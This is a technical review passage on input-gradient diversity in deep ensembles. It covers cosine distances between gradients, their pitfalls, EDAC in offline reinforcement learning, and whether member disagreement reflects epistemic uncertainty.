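The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function $q(x)$ to all of a network's logits therefore changes each logit's input gradient by $\nabla q(x)$ but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradients unchanged.

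For example, let one member have the logits $x_1$ and 0 for two classes, and let another have $x_1 + 10x_2$ and $10x_2$. The two members give the same probabilities for every input. The gradients of their first logits are (1, 0) and (1, 10), which have a cosine distance of 0.90, but the gradients of their log-probabilities are identical, so the distance is 0.

If both members add the same function of the input to every logit, that function can also hide a real difference between them. Suppose their logit gradients are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and the 10 comes from the shared function. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but without the shared function the gradients would be orthogonal.

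Srinivas and Fleuret interpret a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density for images of that class. They hypothesise that logit gradients look meaningful because this density resembles the distribution of the training images. If so, the logit gradients of ensemble members trained on the same photographs may share a component that reflects what photographs look like and has no effect on the choice between classes.

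*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how large the effect of the common function can be. The paper alters a pretrained VGG19 image classifier so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of its final pooling layer but its probabilities do not change. Heatmaps computed from the logits then highlight the upper left corner, whatever the picture shows, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stay the same. These heatmaps come from a hidden layer, but the same argument applies to gradients at the input. Ordinary training does not manipulate the logits deliberately, but the cross-entropy loss still leaves the common function undetermined.

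Log-probability gradients are therefore the safer choice. For one fixed class, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the cross-entropy loss all lie along the same line, so the cosine between two members is the same for all three. With only two classes, the difference between the logits, which Ross and colleagues use, also gives the same cosine.

With more classes, log-probability gradients have a complication of their own. Let $y$ be the correct class, and let $p_k$ and $z_k$ be the probability and logit of class $k$. Then

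$$\nabla \ln p_y = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k)$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of terms that each compare the correct class with one other class, and the most likely of the other classes has the most weight. Suppose two members both assign 99% probability to "cat" for a picture of a cat. If one assigns most of the remaining 1% to "dog" and the other assigns most of it to "frog", their gradients will probably point in different directions. Part of the cosine distance then reflects which class each member ranks second.

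Using only the correct class also leaves out differences in how the members treat the other classes. A full comparison would need the gradient of every output, which takes a separate backward pass for each class. Trinh and colleagues avoid these extra passes, and they argue that the correct class is the relevant one if the aim is for members to find different features that explain the label.

### Gradient length and noise

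Two members with the gradients (3, 0) and (0.01, 0) have a cosine distance of 0, although the first is 300 times as sensitive to changes in the input. A confident member and an uncertain one can therefore have gradients that point in the same direction but affect the ensemble's prediction very differently.

Trinh and colleagues discard the gradient's length because it fluctuates during training and shrinks as the network's confidence in the correct label grows. Without rescaling, the few examples on which the networks still have low confidence would dominate a comparison of gradients.

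A drawback of rescaling is that it gives a tiny gradient the same weight as a large one. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that loss gradients are close to zero for very confident predictions, so noise, for instance from training, can easily dominate them. This is less of a problem with two classes, where the log-probability gradient is $(1-p_y)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor cancels in the cosine, so high confidence alone does not change the direction, though rounding errors can. With more classes, the direction also depends on the tiny probabilities of the other classes, which training hardly constrains once the probability of the correct class is near 1.

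Programs usually add a small constant, such as the $10^{-12}$ in FoRDE's training algorithm, to the gradients' lengths to avoid dividing by zero. If two gradients are much shorter than the constant, the computed cosine approaches 0 and the distance approaches 1, even if the gradients are parallel. Anyone reporting an average distance should therefore check how many inputs with such short gradients it includes.

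A network's gradient can also change direction between almost identical inputs. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures this as the average cosine between a network's gradient at an image and its gradients at slightly perturbed copies. The average was 0.85 for a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for a standard ResNet50 on ImageNet. It was 0.98 to 1.00 for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors.

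These figures give a rough idea of how much distance noise could produce. Suppose every member's gradient had a stable part that all members share and an unrelated noisy part that varies between perturbed copies. With a consistency of 0.64, two members would have a cosine of about 0.64 and a distance of 0.36. Under these assumptions, noise could explain a moderate distance but not one near 1. Averaging each member's gradient over several perturbed copies before computing the cosine could reduce the effect of noise.

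### Units and data directions

The cosine distance depends on the units of the features. Suppose two models have input gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, so their distance is 1. If the first feature is a length in millimetres, switching to centimetres multiplies its derivative by 10, and the gradients become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is now 99/101, or about 0.98, so the distance falls to about 0.02 even though neither model has changed.

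Ross and colleagues list this sensitivity among the limitations of their method and recommend standardising the features first, so that each has the same spread. The problem is smaller for photographs, whose pixels all have the same range.

In the statistical derivation, a choice of units is a choice of perturbation. The plain cosine assumes equal and independent noise in every feature. If the noise instead has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, the correlation between two members' changes becomes

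$$\mathrm{Corr}(\Delta f_i, \Delta f_j) \approx \frac{g_i^\top \Sigma\, g_j}{\sqrt{g_i^\top \Sigma\, g_i}\ \sqrt{g_j^\top \Sigma\, g_j}}$$

Using the data covariance for $\Sigma$ can completely change the measured distance. In the two-feature example, the training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the features always vary together. Perturbations that vary the features in this way change A's and B's scores by the same amount, because A and B differ only in a direction in which the data never vary. These changes have correlation 1, so the corresponding distance is 0, whereas the plain cosine distance is 1.

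Ross and colleagues recognise this problem for images and suggest projecting both gradients onto the surface on which the data lie before taking the cosine. In a toy test with a curved two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space, penalising the ordinary squared cosine changed the decision boundaries on the sheet only slightly, while penalising the projected version made them as different as possible. The surface is unknown for real images, so one would have to approximate it, for instance with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

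A simple calculation shows how much the unprojected distance can mislead. If both gradients have a share $w$ of their squared length inside the data directions, then

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = w\,\cos_{\text{inside}} + (1-w)\,\cos_{\text{outside}}$$

If a gradient's squared length were spread evenly over all 3,072 input directions, the share in the 98 directions that hold most of CIFAR-10's variance, $w$, would be about 0.03. Two members that respond identically in those 98 directions and have unrelated gradients elsewhere would then have a cosine distance of about 0.97. The gradients of trained networks may well have a larger share in those 98 directions, which would lower the distance.

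*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) makes use of this problem. The gradient components outside the data directions depend mainly on the starting weights, so a gradient that recurs across training runs is more likely to concern the data. Melamed and Caruana applied this idea to IMDB film reviews. Each review had 32,000 input dimensions, but about 6,000 captured nearly all the variance.

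In one experiment, extra networks were trained on the same data, and the cosine between their input gradients was computed separately for each word of a review. In a negative review of an action film, the words with the largest gradients were neutral. Among words with small gradients, those whose gradients were most similar across networks came from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". This is only an illustration with selected texts, but it suggests that much of the difference between retrained networks has little to do with the task.

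Another objection, from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that a cosine over the full gradient treats every pixel as an active contributor, although many pixels hardly affect the output of networks trained to resist attacks. This objection seems weaker than the one about data directions, because a component near zero adds little to the dot product or to the lengths. Such pixels therefore matter only if there are very many of them.

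Conversely, members that rely on unrelated properties of the data need not have orthogonal gradients. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves this for classifiers that use statistically independent hidden factors. For example, the first pixel of a two-pixel image might show the sum of an object's brightness and the background's, and the second pixel only the background's. The two brightnesses are independent and have equal variance. A member that uses the object has a gradient along (1, −1), and a member that uses the background has a gradient along (0, 1). Their cosine is −0.71 and their distance 1.71. With the covariance of the data, the formula above gives a correlation of 0, which is correct because the two brightnesses are independent.

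### Chance and measured levels

The distance between two random directions gives a baseline. If the first coordinate axis is aligned with one direction, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The vector's $D$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the squared cosine averages $1/D$. The cosine itself averages 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{D}$. This is about 0.018 for the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.32 for a table with ten features. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable for the table but far above chance for the image.

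In actual gradients, the derivatives for neighbouring pixels are often related, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and makes chance similarity somewhat larger than the formula gives.

The earliest large measurement is in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). They took five pretrained ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and for each pair of networks they averaged the cosine between the two input gradients over the photographs. The averages ranged from 0.01, between GoogLeNet and each of the three ResNets, to 0.04, between the 152-layer and 101-layer ResNets.

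The table compares these results with the figures from Ross and colleagues, Dhawan, and Black and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment. The conversions from squared cosines to distances are approximate and assume that the cosines were positive. The Fashion-MNIST figure is a Pearson correlation, which equals the cosine between the gradients after each gradient's mean is subtracted.

| Networks compared | Inputs | Measured similarity | Approximate cosine distance |
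|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, different starting weights | Five tabular datasets | Squared cosine 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| The same, trained on 1,000 hospital visits | Intensive-care records | Squared cosine 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Small-image classifiers, different starting weights | Fashion-MNIST | Correlation 0.61 | 0.4 |
| Motion networks with the fly's wiring plan | Short films | Cosine 0.14 | 0.86 |
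| Conventional motion networks of equal size | Short films | Cosine −0.08 | 1.08 |
| ResNets of different depths | ImageNet photographs | Cosine 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Networks of different families | ImageNet photographs | Cosine 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The gradients range from nearly parallel to slightly beyond orthogonal. The number of features probably explains part of this range, because the tabular datasets have far fewer features than an image has pixels. But it cannot explain all of it. Fashion-MNIST images have 784 pixels, so chance would usually give a cosine of about 0.04, yet the correlation was 0.61. The networks also differed in depth, training and task.

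None of the near-orthogonal results comes from a typical deep ensemble. Liu and colleagues compared networks with different architectures or depths. Dhawan's figure of −0.08 comes from networks that differ only in their random seed, but it is based on three pairs, which is too few to show that such gradients tend to oppose each other.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris et al., 2020) provides some evidence of higher input-gradient similarity between image networks with the same architecture. The paper compares five independently trained networks with a set of two-class networks, each of which recognises one class. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the largest cosine at each input averaged about 0.2 among the two-class networks and was much higher among the five ordinary ones. However, most of the experiments used adversarial training, which trains networks on images altered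 to fool them, and the largest cosine at an input is always at least as high as the average.

The training method also affects how similar the gradients are. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured the average cosine between the loss gradients of separately trained networks. Adversarial training lowered it, as did label smoothing, which softens the target labels, and three methods that blend, paste together or partly cover training images. Stronger versions of these methods generally lowered it more. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, made the gradients more similar to those of networks trained in other ways.

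On three of the small tabular datasets that Ross and colleagues used (Ionosphere, Sonar and SPECTF), changing the training examples altered the input gradients far more than changing the starting weights did. Networks with different starting weights had squared cosines of about 1, while bagging, which also resamples the data, gave values of 0.4 to 0.5.

### How to read a distance near 1

A distance near 1 at an input means that tiny, independent perturbations of equal scale to the features change the two outputs almost independently. The members may still have something in common, because even a small cosine can have large effects in a high-dimensional space.

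In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the average cosine between the gradients of VGG-16 and each of the other four networks was 0.02. If the images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, this is about eight times the chance level for a single image, which is about 0.0026. To first order, a step along VGG-16's gradient therefore moves another network's output about eight times as far as a typical random step of the same length, and on average in the harmful direction.

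Liu and colleagues altered each photograph with one large step along VGG-16's gradient, and the accuracy of the other four networks fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Random noise of about the same size left their accuracy between 67% and 86%. The steps were too large for the first-order calculation to be accurate, but the contrast suggests that networks with nearly orthogonal gradients can still be related. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' decision boundaries aligned well.

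Ensemble members can have a distance near 1 and still make similar predictions on familiar data. When Ross and colleagues trained networks with LIT to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, the average squared cosine fell to 0, meaning the members' input gradients were orthogonal. The correlation between the members' errors on randomly held-out mushrooms was still 0.9.

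## What different gradients imply about predictions away from the data

An input gradient describes how a network responds to tiny changes, but unfamiliar inputs can lie far from the training data. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the pixel range moves the image a distance of about 5.5 in input space. Whether different gradients lead to different predictions that far away depends on how the members' outputs change along the way.

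### Gradients everywhere and gradients at the training inputs

Trinh and colleagues motivate FoRDE with the fact that input gradients determine a function up to an added constant. They conclude that members with different gradients must be different functions. The fact follows from adding up the gradient along the straight line between two inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$f(b) - f(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(a + t(b-a)\big)\cdot(b-a)\,dt$$

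If two functions have the same gradient everywhere, they can differ only by a constant. But calculating how a function changes between a training input and a point away from the data requires integrating its gradient along the whole line between them, and FoRDE compares gradients only at the training inputs.

Different gradients at a single training input are enough to prove that two functions differ, because a function cannot have two gradients at the same point. This does not show how much they differ, or where. Take a function of one variable that is zero everywhere except close to 0:

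$$h(x) = x\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|x|}{0.01}\right)$$

A function can have a slope of 1 at 0, never exceed 0.0025 in absolute value, and be zero at every input more than 0.01 from 0. Adding it to an ensemble member's output changes the gradient at 0 by 1 but barely changes the predictions. Adding a copy centered at each training input would produce a new member with a different gradient at each of those inputs and nearly the same predictions everywhere.

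Conversely, two functions can have identical gradients at all the training inputs and still differ greatly between them.

Trained networks are presumably much smoother than this example. For smooth functions, a difference in gradients does persist at nearby inputs, and we can calculate how much disagreement it produces there.

### How fast nearby predictions diverge

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) presents this calculation for EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), a method that trains agents on recorded data. The derivation works for any ensemble with differentiable outputs.

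Suppose that $M$ members have the same output at an input $x$ and the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$. A step of length $k$ along a unit vector $w$ changes member $j$'s output by about $k\,g_j\cdot w$. The members started from the same value, so only these changes contribute to the variance among them:

$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big[f_j(x+kw)\big] \approx k^2\, w^\top V w, \qquad V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(g_j-\bar g)(g_j-\bar g)^\top$$

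Here $\bar g$ is the average of the members' gradients and $V$ is their covariance matrix. The standard deviation of the members' predictions grows in proportion to the distance from $x$, at a rate that depends on the direction.

In the two-feature example, where the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1),

$$V = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

A step along (1, −1) gives a variance of $k^2/2$, while a step of any length along (1, 1) gives zero variance and so does not reveal the difference between the two members.

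The trace of $V$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance over a full set of perpendicular directions. It has a simple relation to cosine distance if all gradients have length 1. The squared deviation of member $j$ from the average is then $1 - 2g_j\cdot\bar g + \|\bar g\|^2$. Averaging over the members gives An and colleagues' Lemma 1:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,V = 1 - \|\bar g\|^2$$

The squared length of the average gradient contains $M$ products of a gradient with itself, each equal to 1, and $M(M-1)$ cosines between different members. Let $\bar d(x)$ be the average pairwise cosine distance at $x$, so that the average cosine is $1-\bar d(x)$. Then

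$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\big(1-\bar d(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{tr}\,V = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\bar d(x)$$

Input-gradient diversity therefore determines how much of the members' response to a small random perturbation is disagreement. For a random direction in $D$ dimensions, the expected variance among the members is $k^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,V/D$, and the expected squared change in any one member's output is $k^2/D$. Their ratio, $\mathrm{tr}\,V$, is the fraction of the expected squared response that is disagreement. For ten members with an average distance of 1, this fraction is 90%, and the other 10% is a change they share. With an average distance of 0.1, only 9% is disagreement.

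### Directions in which members still agree

An and colleagues use the trace to show what happens when gradients are too similar. Let $1-\varepsilon$ be the lowest cosine between any two members. According to their Proposition 1, if the members agree at $x$ and are linear around it, there is a direction $w$ in which

$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big[f_j(x+kw)\big] \le \frac{1}{D}\,\frac{M-1}{M}\,k^2\varepsilon$$

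Every pair's distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so the trace of $V$ is at most $\varepsilon(M-1)/M$. The trace is also the sum of the $D$ eigenvalues of $V$, which are the variances along its principal directions. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed their average, so it is at most $\varepsilon(M-1)/(MD)$.

No eigenvalue is negative, so the largest cannot exceed the trace. If the gradients are closely aligned, the members will therefore hardly disagree in any direction near $x$.

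Large distances between gradients do not ensure disagreement in every direction, because $V$ is built from $M$ deviations that add up to zero. Its rank, the number of independent directions with any variance, is therefore at most $M-1$. Ten members with 3,072 input features must agree to first order along at least 3,063 perpendicular directions, however different their gradients are. An ensemble would need at least 3,073 members to disagree in every direction.

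In at least 3,062 of these directions, no member's output changes to first order. If the right answer changes there, no member's prediction will reflect the change, and the members' agreement will look like certainty.

Members with different gradients can also have outputs that all change by the same amount in some direction. If ten members have orthogonal gradients of length 1, a step of length $k$ along the sum of those gradients raises each output by $k/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.32k$. All ten members can therefore become more confident together, even though every pair of gradients has a cosine distance of 1.

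This is consistent with the 90% figure, which is an average over random directions. A random perturbation almost always has a small component in the nine directions where the members disagree, but a particular shift, such as a change in lighting, may have none.

An and colleagues would ideally maximise the smallest eigenvalue of $V$, which measures disagreement in the direction where the members disagree least. They maximise the trace instead because it takes much less computation. They argue that minimising the cosines spreads the gradients evenly over the unit sphere, which would make every eigenvalue equal to $1/D$. But the trace can be large without an even spread. If two members have the gradient (1, 0) and two have (−1, 0), the trace is 1, its highest possible value, but the smallest eigenvalue is zero because all four agree along the second feature. The smallest eigenvalue is also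 always zero when the ensemble has $D$ members or fewer.

### Longer steps and confident predictions

The variance formula assumes that the members agree at the starting point. If they don't, different gradients can bring their predictions closer together. Suppose one member's output is 1 with a slope of −1, and another's is 0 with a slope of 1. Their gradients are opposite, but after a step of 0.5 both outputs are 0.5.

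Curvature limits how far the formula reaches. Let two members agree at $x$, let the gap between their outputs start to open with slope $s$ along $w$, and let that slope change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. After a step of length $k$, the gap is at least

$$|s|\,k - \tfrac{1}{2}Lk^2$$

This guaranteed gap is largest at $k = |s|/L$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With $s = 1$ and $L = 10$, it peaks at 0.05 after a step of 0.1. Beyond 0.2, the members may still disagree, but their gradients at $x$ no longer guarantee it. For standard image networks the guaranteed range is probably short, since *The Scissors Effect* found that their gradients change direction even between nearly identical images.

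The variance also depends on gradient length, which cosine distance ignores. Two orthogonal gradients of length 1 give a trace of 0.5, while two of length 0.01 give 0.00005 at the same cosine distance. In the second case, a nearby input would need to be a hundred times as far away to produce the same standard deviation.

This matters in practice for confident classifiers, whose log-probability gradients are small. FoRDE's rescaling keeps the repulsion active during training, but it does not make the networks more sensitive to changes in the input.

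Even a sizeable gap between logits may hardly affect the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, the second logit is fixed at 0, and the first logits of two members differ by 1:

| First logits | Probabilities of the first class | Ensemble mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 7 and 6 | 0.9991 and 0.9975 | 0.0002 |

The gap is the same in both rows, but the mutual information is more than a hundred times smaller in the second because softmax is nearly flat at high confidence. If confidence stays high as the input moves away from the data, the usual uncertainty measure will reflect little of the difference between the members' logits.

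The units inside the network can also flatten out. Ross and colleagues found that LIT worked well with rectifier units, whose output keeps growing as their input grows, but behaved inconsistently with sigmoid and tanh units, which level off. They suggest this may be due to how the units extrapolate. A difference in slope at the training data persists much farther if the outputs continue roughly in a straight line.

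### Data directions and independent features

If new inputs stay on the surface where the data lie, only the directions along that surface matter. Let the columns of a matrix $J$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the surface at $x$, so that a step on the surface has the form $w = Ju$. The variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big[f_j(x+kJu)\big] \approx k^2\, u^\top \big(J^\top V J\big)\,u$$

The parts of the gradients that point off the surface have no effect here, so only the projected gradients $J^\top g_j$ matter, and these are what Ross and colleagues suggest comparing. For data without a known surface, they also suggest learning a compressed representation and applying LIT to that instead of the raw input.

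Whether projecting the gradients onto the data surface helps depends on the type of distribution shift. An unusual photograph of a frog may stay close to the surface, but random pixel noise moves an image away from it. If the surface has 98 dimensions out of 3,072, only about 3% of the noise's squared length lies along it. The projected gradients would then leave out most of what determines the disagreement on noisy images.

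A further assumption is that members with orthogonal gradients rely on different evidence. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* gives a counterexample. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, two hidden vectors $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and Gaussian, with means $y\mu_1$ and $y\mu_2$ and unit variance in every coordinate. $Z_1$ has more coordinates than $Z_2$. The observed input has two parts:

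$$X = \Big(g\big(Z_1 - (Z_2, 0)\big),\ Z_2\Big)$$

Here $g$ is any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse, and the zeros in $(Z_2, 0)$ give the vectors the same length. One classifier makes the best possible use of $Z_1$ and another of $Z_2$. Their evidence is independent given the label.

According to Proposition 6, the expected dot product of the two classifiers' input gradients is zero only if $\mu_2$ is orthogonal to the matching coordinates of $\mu_1$. Independence does not require this orthogonality. The first classifier must add $Z_2$ back to recover $Z_1$ from the input, so both classifiers respond to the same observed features.

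Proposition 7 shows that a penalty on the squared cosine can even favour the wrong classifier. It adds a third classifier, which reuses some coordinates of $Z_1$ and is as accurate as the one that uses $Z_2$. Under certain conditions, the third classifier's gradient is closer to orthogonal to the first classifier's than the $Z_2$ classifier's gradient is.

The paper's numerical example illustrates this once we transpose its matrix to correct the derivatives. $Z_1$ has three coordinates, $Z_2$ has two, and all the means are $y$. The last column gives the correlation, conditional on the label, between each classifier's log-odds and the first classifier's.

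| Evidence used | Direction of the input gradient | Cosine with the first gradient | Correlation with the first log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of $Z_1$ | (2, 5, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Two coordinates of $Z_1$ | (−1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.82 |
| All of $Z_2$ | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |

The classifier that reuses $Z_1$ has a gradient orthogonal to the first classifier's, but both would fail if a shift made $Z_1$ misleading. The classifier that uses $Z_2$ would keep working, although its gradient has a lower cosine distance from the first classifier's. Training an ensemble for orthogonal gradients could therefore favor the classifier that adds less new evidence.

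This example shows that orthogonal gradients do not always mean independent evidence. It is artificial, so it does not establish how often real features mix in this way.

### A test in offline reinforcement learning

An and colleagues tested gradient diversity in offline reinforcement learning, where disagreement has a direct practical use. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high total reward, and an offline agent learns only from recorded actions. A Q-network estimates the future reward of taking a given action in a given state. If it overestimates an action that is missing from the recordings, the agent will favour that action and cannot correct the mistake by trying it.

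The usual remedy is to use a cautious estimate of each action's value. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. SAC-N, an extension by An and colleagues, uses the lowest of $N$ estimates. If the estimates are roughly Gaussian, this is about the same as subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their average. By their formula, the multiple is about 1.6 for 10 networks, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Going from 50 to 500 networks increases the penalty by only about a third, so raising the standard deviation on unfamiliar actions could make the agent cautious with less computation.

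EDAC tries to do this by adding to the training loss the cosines between the networks' gradients at the recorded states and actions. It differentiates with respect to the action and holds the state fixed. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, the Q-networks do not train independently, because they all learn from the same target, which uses the lowest estimate.

The main tests used 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, for three simulated robots called halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

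The first evidence was a correlation on one hopper dataset. As the number of networks varied, SAC-N earned less reward when the networks' gradients were more aligned, as measured by the lowest cosine between any two of them. This result is hard to interpret because the lowest cosine tends to fall as the number of pairs grows, even if typical gradients are no more diverse, and 10 networks form 45 pairs while 500 form 124,750. More networks also increase the penalty directly.

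Across the 18 datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5, so the gradient term hardly changed the final scores, but it reduced the number of networks needed. On the hopper tasks, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks, while An and colleagues report that EDAC needed fewer than 50. Two of the 18 EDAC results, both on data from random actions, came from runs with the weight of the gradient term set to zero.

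A better test of the gradient term itself keeps the number of networks at 50 and varies only its weight. These are the average scores on the hopper datasets:

| Source of the recorded actions | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium policy | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Medium and expert policies | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
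| Training history up to medium level | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Training history up to expert level | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |

On recordings from one fixed medium or expert policy, the term raised performance from near-total failure to expert level. It made almost no difference on the two training histories at a weight of 1, and it hurt performance on the random data at every weight tested. An and colleagues attribute the harm to the term keeping the agent closer to the recorded actions, which is a poor strategy if those actions are bad.

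An and colleagues also tested whether it is enough to reward disagreement between the estimates directly. On the walker2d expert data, they replaced the gradient term with one that increases the variance of the estimates at recorded actions. The raw return was between 20 and 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the estimates was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC.

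The EDAC networks nearly agreed on the recorded actions, with a standard deviation of about 0.3% of the average estimate, and disagreed almost nine times as much on random actions. This is the most direct support for the idea that different gradients lead to different predictions away from the data. However, the comparison did not include SAC-N, so it does not show how much of the contrast came from the gradient term. Q-networks trained without that term also disagree more on random actions.

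Hopper has three action dimensions, and each of the other robots has six. Ten networks can disagree in up to nine independent directions, more than enough to cover six dimensions. The tests therefore avoided the rank problem that ten image classifiers face.

Experiments with a simulated robotic hand come a little closer to that problem. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, and EDAC used 20 networks for the task of turning a pen, so at least five directions had no first-order disagreement. EDAC still scored 52.1 on a small set of human demonstrations, while SAC-N scored 9.5 with 100 networks. Evidently, EDAC can help without disagreement in every direction. But 20 networks on 24 dimensions is very different from ten on 3,072, and both methods scored close to zero on most of the other hand tasks.

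### Later work on EDAC

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, obtained similar results without a gradient term. They trained SAC-N on batches of 10,000 examples instead of 256 and raised the learning rate to match. Their method needed at most 50 networks. On nine of the D4RL datasets, it and EDAC both averaged 93.4, compared with 92.6 for the original SAC-N.

This comparison uses the original EDAC scores, so it is not an independent replication. But Nikulin and colleagues also reimplemented EDAC to measure its training time, and counted a run as finished once it came within two points of the published score. The times they report suggest that the scores are reproducible. EDAC took about as long as SAC-N to finish because it needed more training steps.

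Their explanation also relies on disagreement between the Q-networks. During training, the standard deviation of the networks' predictions settles at a stable value for recorded actions but keeps growing for random ones. Larger batches make this gap grow faster. In experiments on two datasets, SAC-N with ordinary batches reached the same ratio between the two standard deviations as with larger batches, but only after much longer training. Explicit gradient diversity is therefore one of several ways to make Q-networks disagree on unfamiliar actions.

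Even with 50 networks, larger batches did not give Nikulin and colleagues competitive results on the hopper dataset recorded from a medium policy, where the gradient term had made one of the biggest differences. After they added layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each network, 25 networks were enough.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026) argue in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ensembles of Q-networks often need many members and tend to mix epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the environment. Their method replaces the ensemble's lowest estimate with a set of plausible values for all actions together, and it beat SAC-N on several tasks with little data. The main results do not report EDAC separately, so they give little evidence about gradient diversity itself.

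Chenreddy and Delage also adapt EDAC's similarity measure to tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as moving left or right, where there is no gradient with respect to the action. For each network, they list the differences in value between the recorded action and each of the others, then take the cosine between two networks' lists. This avoids extrapolating across actions, because a cosine below 1 means the networks must disagree about the relative value of at least one available action. A difference between gradients guarantees disagreement only close to the recorded action.

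## Whether disagreement between members measures epistemic uncertainty

The EDAC networks nearly agreed on recorded actions and disagreed widely on random ones. Whether such disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty is a separate question, and the answer does not depend on what made the members differ. Most of the evidence therefore comes from plain deep ensembles, trained without a gradient term.

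### Members as samples of plausible functions

Suppose the members of an ensemble fit the training data equally well. Where the data are dense, training leads them to about the same prediction, because a different one would increase the loss. Where there are no data, the loss does not favour any answer, so each member's prediction depends on its starting weights. The spread of the predictions then shows how weakly the data constrain the answer. Members A and B of the two-feature example disagree in this way at (1, −1), where the data do not determine the score.

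The Bayesian version of this argument makes "how far" precise. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that expresses which functions are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. The prediction averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

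$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

If the members were independent draws from the posterior, their average prediction would approximate this integral, and with enough members the ensemble mutual information would approximate the posterior's epistemic uncertainty.

This condition is hard to meet. Engineers choose the distribution of starting weights to make training work, not to express beliefs about the right function, and gradient descent does not sample from a posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg note that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that requires a great deal of computation, can provide a reference posterior for a neural network, and that approximations requiring little computation often differ from it substantially. The quality of the posterior is also limited by the quality of its prior.

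### Three standards

Disagreement could still be useful without matching a posterior. It might meet any of three standards:

- It rises under shift, meaning that it is higher on average for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.
- It ranks inputs by error, so that predictions with more disagreement are more often wrong.
- Its size matches a posterior, meaning that the value at each input equals the result of an exact Bayesian calculation with a stated prior.

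Multiplying every disagreement value by ten would not change whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs or how it ranks inputs, but the values would no longer match a posterior. Disagreement can also rise on average and still rank inputs poorly, if the values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap a lot. A good ranking is enough for a system that sends its most doubtful cases to a person, but a system that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from an estimated reward also needs the disagreement values to be about the right size.

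### Disagreement on shifted images

There is good evidence that disagreement rises under shift. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, and on SVHN, whose house-number photographs belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They compared a deep ensemble of four networks with BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. The table gives the average ensemble mutual information over five random seeds.

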